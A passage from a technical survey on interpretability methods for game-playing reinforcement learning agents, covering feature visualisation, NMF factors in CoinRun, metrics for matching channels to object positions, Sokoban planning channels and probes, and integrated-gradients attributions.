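An ordinary generator of this kind tends to leave out small objects such as the ball in Pong, which covers so few pixels that omitting it hardly affects the average error. The team therefore gave more weight to errors in regions that mattered to the agent, and added a penalty when the agent's outputs differed between the real and the redrawn frame. They tested the improved generator by having agents play from redrawn frames. In Pong the agent averaged 14 points on real frames, −8 with an ordinary generator and 14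 with the improved one. In Q\*bert the score fell from 64 to 31 even with the improved generator, so the redrawn frames still lacked something the agent relied on, and an image optimised through that generator could lack it too.

Whichever of a Seaquest agent's actions the team maximised, many of the resulting screens had a nearly empty oxygen meter, although surfacing is the only sensible move in that situation. The team suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface, and found that in actual play it died most often from suffocation.

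These experiments targeted the agent's outputs, but the same approach works for internal units. In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues applied it to an agent with memory, using a generator that produces whole sequences of play. They point out that an agent can also use the game itself as memory, since its past actions leave traces on the screen, which unrealistic images destroy.

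Using a generator also gives up a claimed advantage of optimisation. Supporters argue that optimised images isolate what causes a unit to respond, while real images may include things that merely accompany the cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) explains this argument and then tests it. A generator trained on CoinRun levels where the coin always stands beside a wall will probably draw the wall along with the coin.

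### How far to trust an optimised image

An optimised image can look convincing and still be misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined this in GoogLeNet, where the method seems to work. They optimised an image for each class, such as "cat", and measured how closely its activations in every layer matched those of real photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0, so the network largely processed them differently from real photographs before reaching the same output.

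The team also proved a more general limit. A researcher who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations, and which images produce them, still cannot predict whether a new image's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of that range unless they make strong assumptions about the unit. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and advise combining them with real examples.

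Newer methods try to make the images more natural. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the distribution of features in real images, because standard methods often produce artifacts or repeated patterns. But natural appearance and strong activation are separate goals. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised images for a model of the brain's responses, and did so several times for a region that responds to faces. The image with the strongest predicted response wasn't the one that looked most like a face. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye, but a researcher who expects faces will tend to choose the most face-like result.

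### Collecting examples from recorded play

The second method uses *dataset examples*, which are real game images, or patches of them, that strongly activate a channel. In an experiment on image classifiers, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) showed participants strongly activating images and asked which of two other images would also strongly activate the channel. Optimised images helped, but real ones helped more. The task measured prediction, so participants could have done well by noticing something that usually appears alongside whatever activates the channel.

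Such and colleagues built an automatic patch finder for Atari agents. It records a channel's activation map for every frame of play, along with the highest value in each map and its location. It then sorts the frames by that value and cuts out the receptive field of the unit that produced it. For an agent trained on Seaquest with Ape-X, another variant of DQN, the top patches for one channel contained submarines. The team had already noticed this channel in videos of the agent's activations, so the patches served as a check. They found no such specialised channel in agents trained by evolutionary methods, which make random changes to the weights and keep the ones that score well.

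### Combining channels with NMF

Looking at one channel at a time can be confusing when several channels respond to the same object, or when one channel responds to several objects. The CoinRun developers therefore first summarised the channels with *non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF).

They sampled a few thousand screens at wide intervals from the agent's play and recorded the activations of layer 2b. They made each of the 1,024 positions on every screen a row in one large table, with a column for each of the layer's 32 channels. Three thousand screens would give about three million rows. NMF approximates this table, *A*, by the product of two smaller ones:

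$$\min_{W,F}\;\lVert A - WF\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad W\ge 0,\; F\ge 0$$

Each row of *F* is a *factor*, a combination of channels in fixed proportions. Each row of *W* gives the amount of every factor at one position. Because no entry in either matrix can be negative, factors can't cancel each other out. The method suits these activations because the network has already set all negative values to zero.

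A small invented example has two channels, four positions and two factors. The coin factor is (2, 1), meaning two parts of channel 1 to one part of channel 2. The wall factor is (0, 1).

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Amount of coin factor | Amount of wall factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole coin | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Edge of a coin | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wall | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Empty sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

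The first row is correct, since 2 × (2, 1) + 0 × (0, 1) = (4, 2). If a researcher ranked positions by channel 2 alone, the wall would come first and the coin second, and the channel would seem to have no clear meaning. Ranking by the two factors instead separates the wall from the coin.

The result depends on how many factors the researcher allows. With one, the best fit is roughly (0.80, 0.60). It accounts for 81% of the table's total squared activation, but it mixes the two objects, and the factor is 41% as strong on the wall as on the whole coin. With two, the coin and wall factors reproduce the table perfectly, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the original channels, so the fit gives no reason to prefer the coin and wall factors. Larger tables constrain the answer more, but a factor is still one possible summary of the channels.

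NMF also ignores location. Shuffling the rows would give the same factors, because the calculation never uses the fact that two positions are neighbours.

Once the factors are fixed, the researcher finds the positions where each factor is largest and cuts a patch from the screen at each one. The CoinRun developers limited how many examples could come from the same position, to make the patches more varied. Their factors each consisted almost entirely of one channel, so labeling a factor is close to labeling a channel. They also applied NMF to attributions, which measure a unit's contribution to the output, and got more relevant results when they allowed only a few factors.

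*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used NMF on a chess network whose layers keep the board's 8×8 grid. It extracted 36 factors for each of 20 blocks of layers, using 10,000 positions. An early factor marked squares that a piece could reach diagonally, at first only up to three squares away. Another represented the number of the opponent's pieces that could move to each square. Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. The paper suggests that the number of factors may be wrong, that some factors may be too complex to interpret without looking at earlier layers, or that units may no longer correspond to the squares at their positions, as with the shifted channels in the Sokoban agent.

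### The sixteen factors in CoinRun

The developers displayed patches for 16 factors of layer 2b and wrote a label for each.

| Type | Labels |
|---|---|
| Walls and platforms | Short left-facing wall; long left-facing wall; step; left end of platform (two factors); right end of platform (two factors) |
| Boxes | Left edge; top left corner |
| Coin and hazard | Coin; buzzsaw |
| Screen border | Top or right edge |
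| Ambiguous | Speed display or left edge of screen; buzzsaw or platform; player or enemy moving right; left end of platform or bottom or right of screen |

Most of these labels describe an edge, an end or a corner rather than a whole object. That fits the developers' idea that the agent relies on small arrangements of pixels. It also fits the game, where the end of a platform matters more to a jump than its middle.

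The labels could be ambiguous for several reasons. The agent may not need to distinguish two objects that share a few pixels, or NMF may have merged two channels, as the single factor did in the example above. A channel may also respond to different things in different parts of the screen. Ordinary dataset examples can't separate these possibilities because they show each patch without its location.

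### Choosing an example for each position

CoinRun screens have a more fixed layout than photographs, with the player always in the centre and the speed display always in the top left corner. The developers therefore made a *spatially-aware* version of the display, a mosaic laid out like the game screen. For each position in the grid, they found the screen with the highest activation at that position and placed its patch there. They limited how often one screen could appear and made patches with weak activations transparent.

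For the coin factor, the left half of the mosaic is mostly transparent because coins never appear there. The exception is the top left corner, where the factor responds strongly when the square for horizontal speed is white, which means the player is running right at full speed. A standard set of top patches could easily show only coins and leave out this second response.

The agent can presumably use one channel for both coins and speed because they never appear in the same place, so later layers can distinguish them by position. A researcher who summed the channel's activity over the whole screen to detect coins would sometimes detect speed instead. Judging from the mosaic, leaving the corner out of the sum would correct this.

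The mosaic still shows only one example for each position, the patch that activates the channel most. If a channel has two roles at the same position, the mosaic will show only the one with the stronger activation.

### What the strongest examples leave out

The factor labelled "buzzsaw or platform" illustrates the main weakness of this method. All its top patches contain buzzsaws, but in ordinary play the factor is often active on platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. A slightly stronger response to buzzsaws is enough to put them at the top of the ranking, even if the factor usually responds to something else.

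The error can be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that out of 1,000 patches, 20 contain a platform with a buzzsaw and give an activation of 10, 180 contain a plain platform and give 6, and the rest give 0. Of the patches that activate the factor, 90% have no buzzsaw, but "buzzsaw" looks like a perfect label if only the top 20 are examined, because they all contain one. Across all 1,000 patches, activation has a correlation of 0.98 with the presence of a platform and 0.48 with the presence of a buzzsaw.

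*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a label by this correlation, calculated over all inputs. Earlier studies asked people whether a label matched the most activating images, which doesn't test whether it also fits weaker activations or whether everything the label describes activates the unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also requires a good explanation to cover both the inputs that activate a unit and those that don't. This is expensive with photographs because people have to label them. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate the full cost at about $600 for one unit and one label, and they cut it about 150-fold by choosing more informative images and combining people's answers more efficiently. A game program already stores the positions of its objects, so a researcher can often get the labels for free.

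The choice of cut-off matters as well. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that when strong activations are rare, many of the images above a threshold lie only just above it. Moving the threshold slightly can replace many of the examples and change the apparent meaning of a feature. Their alternative gives every image *x* with activation *s*(*x*) a probability that rises smoothly with the activation:

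$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is how common the image normally is, and *β* sets how strongly the selection favours high activations. In a simple simulation, at the highest activation level tested, a small change in the target activation altered this selection about half as much as it altered a selection with a hard threshold. Zhou and colleagues use the formula to guide an image generator, but a researcher could also apply it to recorded game screens. The sample would then include plain platforms along with the buzzsaws.

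Cutting out a patch can hide the cause of an activation. If the patch is smaller than the receptive field, the pixels responsible may lie outside it. If it covers the whole field, as in the Atari patch finder, it may contain several objects without showing which one caused the activation. An Atari unit also receives four frames, so a still patch can't show whether the unit responds to any submarine or only to one moving left. In an agent with memory, the cause may not be on the current screen.

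The recorded play is also a selective sample. A skilled agent rarely gets into situations it has learned to avoid, so a channel that responds to them may have few good examples or none. Researchers can add screens from weaker agents or random moves, but then the examples no longer represent how the channel behaves in the trained agent's normal play.

Finally, people write the labels, and they don't always agree. In a study of how the variety of training levels affects CoinRun agents, two researchers separately judged whether the same agents' features made sense. For one agent trained on 10,000 levels, one accepted 90% of the features and the other 56%. Hand inspection is still common. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses an agent's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. It describes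 individual features from the 64 decisions that activate them most and displays the top four boards for each. It also compares groups of features with known facts about the game's rules, a check that doesn't depend on how the top boards look.

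## Matching channel activity to known object positions

A label based on example patches depends on the labeller's judgement. The object positions stored by a game program allow a stricter check. An Atari console, for example, has only 128 bytes of working memory, and *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) points out that these bytes must hold the complete state of the game, including object locations. A researcher can record the true positions alongside a channel's activations for thousands of frames and calculate how well the two agree. However, different measures of agreement can give very different results for the same channel.

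### Four scores on one small grid

Suppose a game screen has 4×4 squares, two of which contain boxes, and a channel has one unit per square. The table shows the channel's activations, with the boxes' squares in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **8** | 5 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **4** |

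To calculate the *correlation*, the researcher represents the boxes as a *mask*, a second grid with 1 on each box and 0 elsewhere. The correlation compares the activation *a* and the mask value *m* across all squares:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\;\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. Here *r* is 0.79, and it would be 1 if the channel had the same value on every box and a single lower value everywhere else.

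*Overlap*, or intersection over union, is the number of squares that are active and hold a box, divided by the number that are active, hold a box, or both. It needs a threshold for counting a square as active. With a threshold of 3, the channel is active on three squares, two of which hold boxes, and the overlap is 2/3. Raising the threshold to 4.5 excludes the box with the weaker activation and halves the overlap to 1/3.

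The *AUC* (area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen box has a higher activation than a randomly chosen empty square, with ties counting as half. The grid has 2 × 14 = 28 pairs of a box and an empty square, and the box has the higher activation in all but one, where the box has 4 and the empty square has 5. The AUC is therefore 27/28, or about 0.96.

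*Probe accuracy* is the share of squares that a trained classifier gets right. With one channel as input, the classifier is effectively a threshold, and a threshold of 3 gets 15 of 16 squares right. Researchers often report *F1* instead, which combines precision (the share of active squares that hold a box, here 2/3) and recall (the share of boxes that are active, here 2/2). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.80 here.

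Adding empty squares with the same mix of activations, until there are 1,400 of them and still only two boxes, shows what happens when boxes are rare. The last column of the next table shows a different channel, whose activation is 5 on all 16 squares of the original grid.

| Score | Original grid | Rare boxes | Channel active everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.79 | 0.16 | Undefined |
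| Overlap at threshold 3 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy at threshold 3 | 94% | 93% | 13% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no box" | 88% | 99.9% | 88% |
| F1 at threshold 3 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

When boxes are rare, the channel's correlation and overlap with box positions fall sharply, even though it responds to boxes and empty squares just as before. It is active on 102 squares, and only two of them hold a box. The AUC doesn't change because it compares one box with one empty square at a time, so it doesn't reflect the 100 false alarms. The 93% accuracy is also misleading, since labeling every square as empty would score higher.

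A channel that is active everywhere has an overlap equal to the share of the screen that the object covers. This share is small for boxes, but if 12 of the 16 squares were floor, the channel's overlap with the floor would be 0.75. A useful channel can also be active everywhere if its background level is high. For example, adding 10 to every activation in the original grid puts every square above the threshold but leaves the correlation and AUC unchanged.

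*Network Dissection* (2017), a method developed for image classifiers, avoids this second problem by setting a separate threshold for each channel, so that only the top 0.5% of its activations count as active. It then calculates the overlap over the whole dataset. The 0.5% cutoff would be too strict for Sokoban, where the four boxes cover 4% of the 100 squares. Even a channel with higher activations on every box than on any other square could be active on only an eighth of the boxes, so its overlap couldn't exceed 0.125.

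All these scores also depend on the channel and the mask lining up. In the original grid, moving the activations up by one square would reduce the overlap to zero, so the Sokoban researchers searched for each channel's spatial offset before scoring it.

### What the Sokoban channels mark

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled all 96 memory channels of the Sokoban agent. They first sorted the channels into seven groups by eye, then reused the regression that had given them the offsets, which has five present and twelve future features. For each of the four directions, the future features record whether a box will leave the square that way, whether the agent will, and whether the agent's next move is in that direction. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

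| Group | What the channels mark | Channels | Correlation, all 17 features | Correlation, 5 present features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 | 66.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Next action, local | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 | Included in agent movement | Included in agent movement |
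| Next action, pooled | The next move, at every square | 4 | Included in agent movement | Included in agent movement |
| Entity | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| Combined path | Moves in two or more directions | 29 | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| No label | No clear pattern | 21 | 40.2% | 15.5% |

For the box-movement channels, removing the future features lowers the correlation from 66% to 21%. The approximate share of the variation that the features explain (the square of the correlation) drops from 44% to 4%. Most of the agent's channels therefore mark squares by what will happen there, and the active squares often contain no object.

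The entity channels are the exception, since the present features predict them almost as well as the full set does. The paper's text gives the present-only correlation as below 20% for all channels, but in its table the correlation is far above 20% for the entity channels and slightly above 20% for the box-movement channels in three of the four directions.

The comparison has a weakness because the features of the current screen describe only the square itself. A channel that responded to a wider pattern on that screen, such as free floor between a box and a target, would also look like one that represents future moves, since boxes often cross such squares.

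Taufeeque and colleagues treat the correlations as lower bounds. A weighted sum of yes-or-no features can't capture activity that builds up gradually, a plan that the agent considered and rejected, or the difference between a move two steps away and one thirty steps away. One channel for the agent's next upward move has a correlation of only 15%, although editing the next-action channels almost always changes the agent's move as intended. This channel should be active only on the agent's square and only when the next move is up, but a weighted sum can only approximate the requirement that both conditions hold.

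The scores also only weakly support the distinction between labelled and unlabelled channels. One unlabelled channel scores 68%, above the average for box-movement channels, while the entity channels range from 39% to 99%. On average, unlabelled channels score only 8 percentage points below combined-path channels. Evidently, seventeen features can predict a channel fairly well even when people see no pattern in it.

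### Labelling channels by AUC

The team also used AUC to measure how far ahead each channel predicts. Short-term channels predict moves well up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict them well from about 10 steps ahead to the end of the episode. The team labeled 8 of the 30 box- and agent-movement channels as long-term by hand. The two kinds can hold different plans for the same square. If one box will move right across a square and another will later move down across it, the later move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, and only then appears in a short-term one.

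The team uses a program to label channels automatically. For each channel, the program calculates the AUC for predicting box or agent moves in each direction. It tries different offsets, and it tries both signs because some channels mark squares with negative values. It assigns a label if the AUC exceeds 0.95. It labels a channel long-term if the channel predicts moves 50 steps away better than the next move, and short-term if the reverse is true. To find the pooled next-action channels, it averages each channel over the board and tests how well that average predicts the next move.

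The team compared the program's results with their hand labels for the original network. The program found all four pooled next-action channels and three of the four local ones, and its F1 for box and agent channels was 73.7%. The team then ran the program on four more networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point.

| Network | Box | Agent | Short-term | Long-term | Next action, local | Next action, pooled |
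|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 33 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 21 | 7 | 26 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 31 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth | 27 | 8 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 | 28 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

All five networks have similar numbers of every channel type, so the arrangement is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the F1 of 73.7% applies only to the original network, because nobody labelled the other four by hand. Even in the original network, the program found 31 box channels, but the team had counted 20. Some of the extra ones may be combined-path channels, since a channel that marks moves in two directions can still predict one of them well. The cut-off is also less strict than it sounds, because the channel in the worked example would pass with an AUC of 0.96 even when boxes are so rare that 100 of its 102 active squares are empty.

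### Single channels compared with probes

Before the channel labels existed, researchers used probes to read the Sokoban agent's plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own agent of the same type and asked, for every square, from which direction the agent will next step onto it and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. The answer to each question is one of the four directions or "never".

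The smallest probe takes the 32 activations of one layer at a single square and has 160 weights. A larger one takes the activations from a 3×3 patch of squares and has 1,440 weights. The probes were trained on 3,000 episodes of play and tested on 1,000 others.

Because the correct answer for most squares is "never", Bush and colleagues report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five answers. If 90% of squares were "never", a probe that always gave that answer would be 90% accurate, but its macro F1 would be 0.19.

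Probes trained on the raw game board did far worse than those trained on the agent's activations. Widening the input from one square to a 3×3 patch greatly improved the board probes but hardly helped the activation probes, so the agent stores information about a square mostly at that square. This comparison also partly addresses the weakness in the present-only regression. If the channels only reflected the arrangement of nearby objects, the 3×3 board probes should have come closer to the activation probes' performance.

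*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes similar probes for the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues later labelled. The probes combine 192 numbers per square, from two kinds of memory grid in all three layers. On hard levels, they predicted the direction in which a box will leave a square with an F1 of 86.4%, and the direction in which the agent will leave a square with an F1 of 72.3%. The paper also compares single channels with a probe and a sparse autoencoder that each combine the channels in the agent's last layer.

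| What is being read | Single channel, F1 | Sparse autoencoder feature, F1 | Probe, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target squares | 97.8% | 98.0% | – |
| Unsolved boxes and targets | 92.8% | 90.7% | – |
| Solved targets | 93.0% | 91.6% | – |
| Next move is left | 85.1% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Next move is right | 91.7% | 85.8% | 92.2% |

The two rows for solved and unsolved objects come from the same channel, which is positive on unsolved boxes and targets and negative on solved ones. A search for strong positive activations would have missed the solved ones.

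Combining channels brings almost no benefit for these facts. It helps more when the information is spread across several channels. For example, the agent has six channels for boxes moving down, three of them long-term, and no single channel covers the whole plan. The box probe predicts moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, so it is a convenient way to read the plan, but it doesn't identify which channels the agent itself uses.

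### Why a probe can rely on the wrong channels

Training fits a probe's weights to the labels without using the rest of the agent's network. Suppose two channels each equal the label plus independent noise of the same size. The best linear probe gives them equal weight, because averaging them cancels some of the noise. If the agent's later layers take input only from the first channel, half of the probe's weight is on a channel that has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

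Many researchers penalise large weights, which favours probes that rely on few channels. But the penalty will favour the unused channel if it has less noise. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this fault to the Sokoban probes partly because editing activations along the probes' weights steered the agent less reliably than editing the labelled channels.

A probe can also be accurate for an unexpected reason. The study with the 192-number probes also tested how well probes could predict the agent's value output. Probes given a layer's activations across the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in that output, and probes given only each channel's average still explained at least 95.2%. The researchers suspect that these probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so that count nearly determines the value. A high score therefore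 doesn't show that the layer contains a separate estimate of the value.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* discusses the same difficulty for chess concepts such as "the opponent's queen can be captured". Tests on new positions can't rule out that a probe is detecting something else that always accompanies the concept. As controls, the team trained some probes on the network's input, to find out what its layers had added, and others to predict random numbers, to check that the probes couldn't fit arbitrary targets. They also balanced the data so that each yes-or-no concept was true in half of the positions. Balancing keeps accuracy meaningful for rare concepts, but like AUC, the resulting accuracy doesn't measure how many false alarms would occur in ordinary play.

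A chess probe reads all 16,384 activations of a layer, with a separate weight for each channel on each square. The team describe a hypothetical channel that marks the opponent's queen whenever the player can capture it. A probe with a penalty might give weight only to the squares where this happens most often and miss the captures that the channel marks elsewhere. The Sokoban probes avoid this problem because they use the same weights at every square.

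Another useful control is a network with random weights. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) tested whether linear probes, each trained on 35,000 frames, could predict facts such as the locations of small objects from the outputs of several networks. An untrained convolutional network was a strong baseline. Random filters still preserve the layout of the screen, so a probe can often locate an object from their output. A probe's success on a trained Atari agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned about the object in training, unless the probe clearly does better than the same probe on an untrained copy. These probes also use a network's whole output, so their scores don't show whether any single channel follows the object.

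### Single units in other game agents

The chess team also examined individual units. For the units at the position of the central square e4, they calculated the covariance between each unit's activation *z* and the presence of each type of piece on each square, over 1.4 million grandmaster positions:

$$\operatorname{cov}(z,x)=\mathbb{E}[zx]-\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[x]=p(1-p)\,(\bar z_{1}-\bar z_{0})$$

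Here *x* is 1 if the piece is on the square and 0 otherwise, *p* is the fraction of positions in which it is there, and *z̄*<sub>1</sub> and *z̄*<sub>0</sub> are the unit's average activations with and without the piece on the square. The second form follows from the first and shows that the score depends on how often the piece is on the square. A piece that is on its square in 1% of positions gets a covariance about 25 times smaller than one that is there half the time, even if both change the unit's activation by the same amount.

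Most of the first-layer units covaried with pieces close to e4, as their small receptive fields would suggest. But one unit that responded to a particular row of pieces on d3, e3 and f3 also covaried with rooks on a1 and a8, which lie outside its receptive field. That row occurs mainly in certain openings, when the rooks are usually still in the corners. The rooks cannot directly affect this unit, but in a later layer, whose receptive fields cover the board, it would be much harder to tell that such a correlation did not reflect direct influence.

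A few units covaried with both bishops and queens, which move diagonally, or with both rooks and queens, which move in straight lines. These units group pieces by how they move, so measuring their covariance with only one type of piece would make them look like poor detectors of it. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles such cases by building labels from several conditions joined by "and" and "or". In a Lunar Lander agent that receives numbers rather than images, it found a unit that activates when the craft is very high or moving fast sideways. A combined label would also suit the CoinRun factor that responds to both coins and the speed display, since neither label alone would score well.

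### When a channel counts as an object detector

Researchers who study image classifiers disagree about whether single units detect objects, and part of the disagreement comes from the scores. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on the same units. One earlier test counted a unit as a detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object. Another compared the unit's average activation on one class, *μ*<sub>A</sub>, with its average on everything else:

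$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\text{not }A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\text{not }A}}$$

Both gave misleadingly high results. The units that seemed most selective missed many examples of their object, responded to many other things, or both.

A game channel could pass the second test in the same way. If its activation is 10 on one coin in ten and on one coinless square in a hundred, and 0 everywhere else, it averages 1 on coins and 0.1 on coinless squares. Its selectivity is then 0.82, although it misses 90% of the coins.

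Gale and colleagues recommend hit rates and false-alarm rates instead. In a game, these rates need to be read alongside how rare the object is. The channel in the worked example has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of only 7%, even when boxes are so rare that nearly all its activity is on empty squares.

Units that pass the overlap test of *Network Dissection* also did poorly on these measures. The test accepts any overlap above 0.04, yet *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that only a small fraction of units pass in the network the test's developers rated most interpretable. The same paper points out that overlap measures only how closely a unit's activity is associated with a concept, not whether the network uses that information.

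The Sokoban agent's best target channel meets a much stricter standard, with a precision of 97.8% and a recall of 97.7%. Each board has four targets, and the channel finds nearly all of them while wrongly marking about one square in every eleven boards. This is easy in Sokoban because each target is a single pixel with its own colour. But Taufeeque and colleagues put the channel in the combined-path group rather than with the entity channels, apparently because it also has weaker, negative activations on squares that boxes will cross.

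## Tracing values and actions back through units to pixels

A channel can match an object's positions almost perfectly and still have little effect on what the agent does. Researchers can calculate that effect from the network's weights by working backwards from an output to the units that produced it. A similar calculation traces a unit's activation back to the pixels in its receptive field. Each calculation produces an *attribution*, which divides the output or activation among earlier units or pixels. Different methods can produce different attributions for the same network and frame.

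### Gradients and saturated units

The *gradient* of an output with respect to a unit is how fast the output changes as the unit's activation rises slightly and the rest of its layer stays fixed. Training uses the same kind of derivatives, so standard software can calculate them for every unit or pixel in one backward pass. Langosco and colleagues made their CoinRun maps this way.

A gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution. If the value output is half of a unit's activation, the gradient is 0.5 whether the activation is 10 or 0, although an inactive unit adds nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives the unit's contribution, which is 5 when the activation is 10 and 0 when it is 0.

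The product is exact only when the output is proportional to the activation. Suppose instead that a coin unit with activation *a* adds min(*a*, 1) to the value, so its contribution stops growing at 1. A network can compute this with one more unit, because min(*a*, 1) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *a*). At an activation of 3, the coin unit adds 1 to the value, but slightly increasing its activation would not change the value. The gradient and the product are therefore both 0, and a map based on either would leave out the coin. The product can also be too large, as it is for a unit that adds to the value only when its activation exceeds 2.

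| Effect on the value | Activation | Actual contribution | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Average gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(*a*, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, *a* − 2) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The last column replaces the gradient at 3 with its average over all activations from 0 to 3, which is 1/3 in both rows. This method is called *integrated gradients*, and for a single unit it always gives the actual contribution.

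### Integrated gradients at a hidden layer

The CoinRun developers applied the method to layer 2b. They treated the network as two functions: *A* turns a screen *x* into the layer's activations, and *F* turns those activations into the value, so V(*x*) = *F*(*A*(*x*)). They then imagined scaling all the activations together from zero to their actual level, using a factor α that runs from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the value changes along the way at the rate

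$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\alpha A(x))=\sum_i A_i(x)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha A(x))$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives *F*(*A*(*x*)) − *F*(0), which is V(*x*) − *F*(0). The right side has one term for each unit, and the integral of that term is the unit's attribution. For the whole layer, this is

$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha\right)\odot A(x)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two grids element by element. Each frame gets 32,768 attributions, one for every unit in the layer, and they add up to V(*x*) − *F*(0).

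*F*(0) is the value the network would output if every activation in the layer were zero. The developers found that it was of the same order as the average value, which makes it a reasonable baseline. The value in CoinRun is roughly the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for delay, so they describe a positive attribution as good news and a negative one as bad news. They approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. In the saturating example above, ten points would give 0.9 instead of 1.

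The two endpoints fix the total, but its division among the units also depends on the path between them. Even with a straight path, a unit's attribution can differ from the change in value caused by removing it. Suppose the value equals the smaller of two activations, 2 for a coin unit and 1 for a wall unit. As α rises, the wall unit's activation stays smaller, so the wall unit gets an attribution of 1 and the coin unit gets 0. Yet setting the coin unit to zero would reduce the value from 1 to 0. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't show that a unit is unnecessary.

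### Coloured maps of objects

To make the attributions readable, the developers summarised the 32 channels with NMF, as they had done with the activations. NMF accepts only non-negative numbers, so they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows of the table. A position with attributions of 0.03 and −0.01 in two channels becomes two rows, one with 0.03 and 0 and the other with 0 and 0.01.

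With four factors, the method picked out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or an enemy moving right. The activation factors had included many platform edges and box corners. If a channel responds strongly to a platform edge but doesn't change the value much, its attributions are small and it has little influence on the factors.

Each factor then gets a colour, and the map shows how much of the attribution at each position belongs to each factor. Positive and negative attributions have separate maps. The developers laid these over the game image, frame by frame, and used them to study why the agent failed in about one level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the player was in the air. The agent has no memory, so it moved too far right and hit the buzzsaw when it reappeared.

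The attributions are concentrated in very few places. In one frame the developers chose as an illustration, ten of the 4,096 combinations of position and factor (four factors on a 32×32 grid) accounted for over 80% of the total absolute attribution. This fits the developers' idea that the agent relies on small arrangements of pixels, which would activate only a few units strongly. The full display blurs the attributions over neighbouring positions, so a larger patch of colour means a stronger attribution, not necessarily a larger object.

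These maps show which positions in layer 2b mattered to the value, but not which pixels activated the units there. Each unit's colour appears near the centre of its 24×24-pixel receptive field, whichever pixels activated it. The factor's label doesn't reliably identify what activated the unit either. The coin channel also responds to the speed display, so coin-coloured attribution in the top left corner would presumably come from the player's speed.

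### Attributions with unexpected signs

Coins usually have positive attributions and enemies negative ones, but in the example frame, the buzzsaw factor had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. The developers' best guess is that this comes from *collinearity*: some features nearly always appear together, so training can divide their effect between them in different ways.

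One example is the end of a level, where a coin and a long wall appear together. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

| What is on the screen | Coin +1, wall +1 | Coin +3, wall −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and long wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
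| Long wall only | +1 | −1 |

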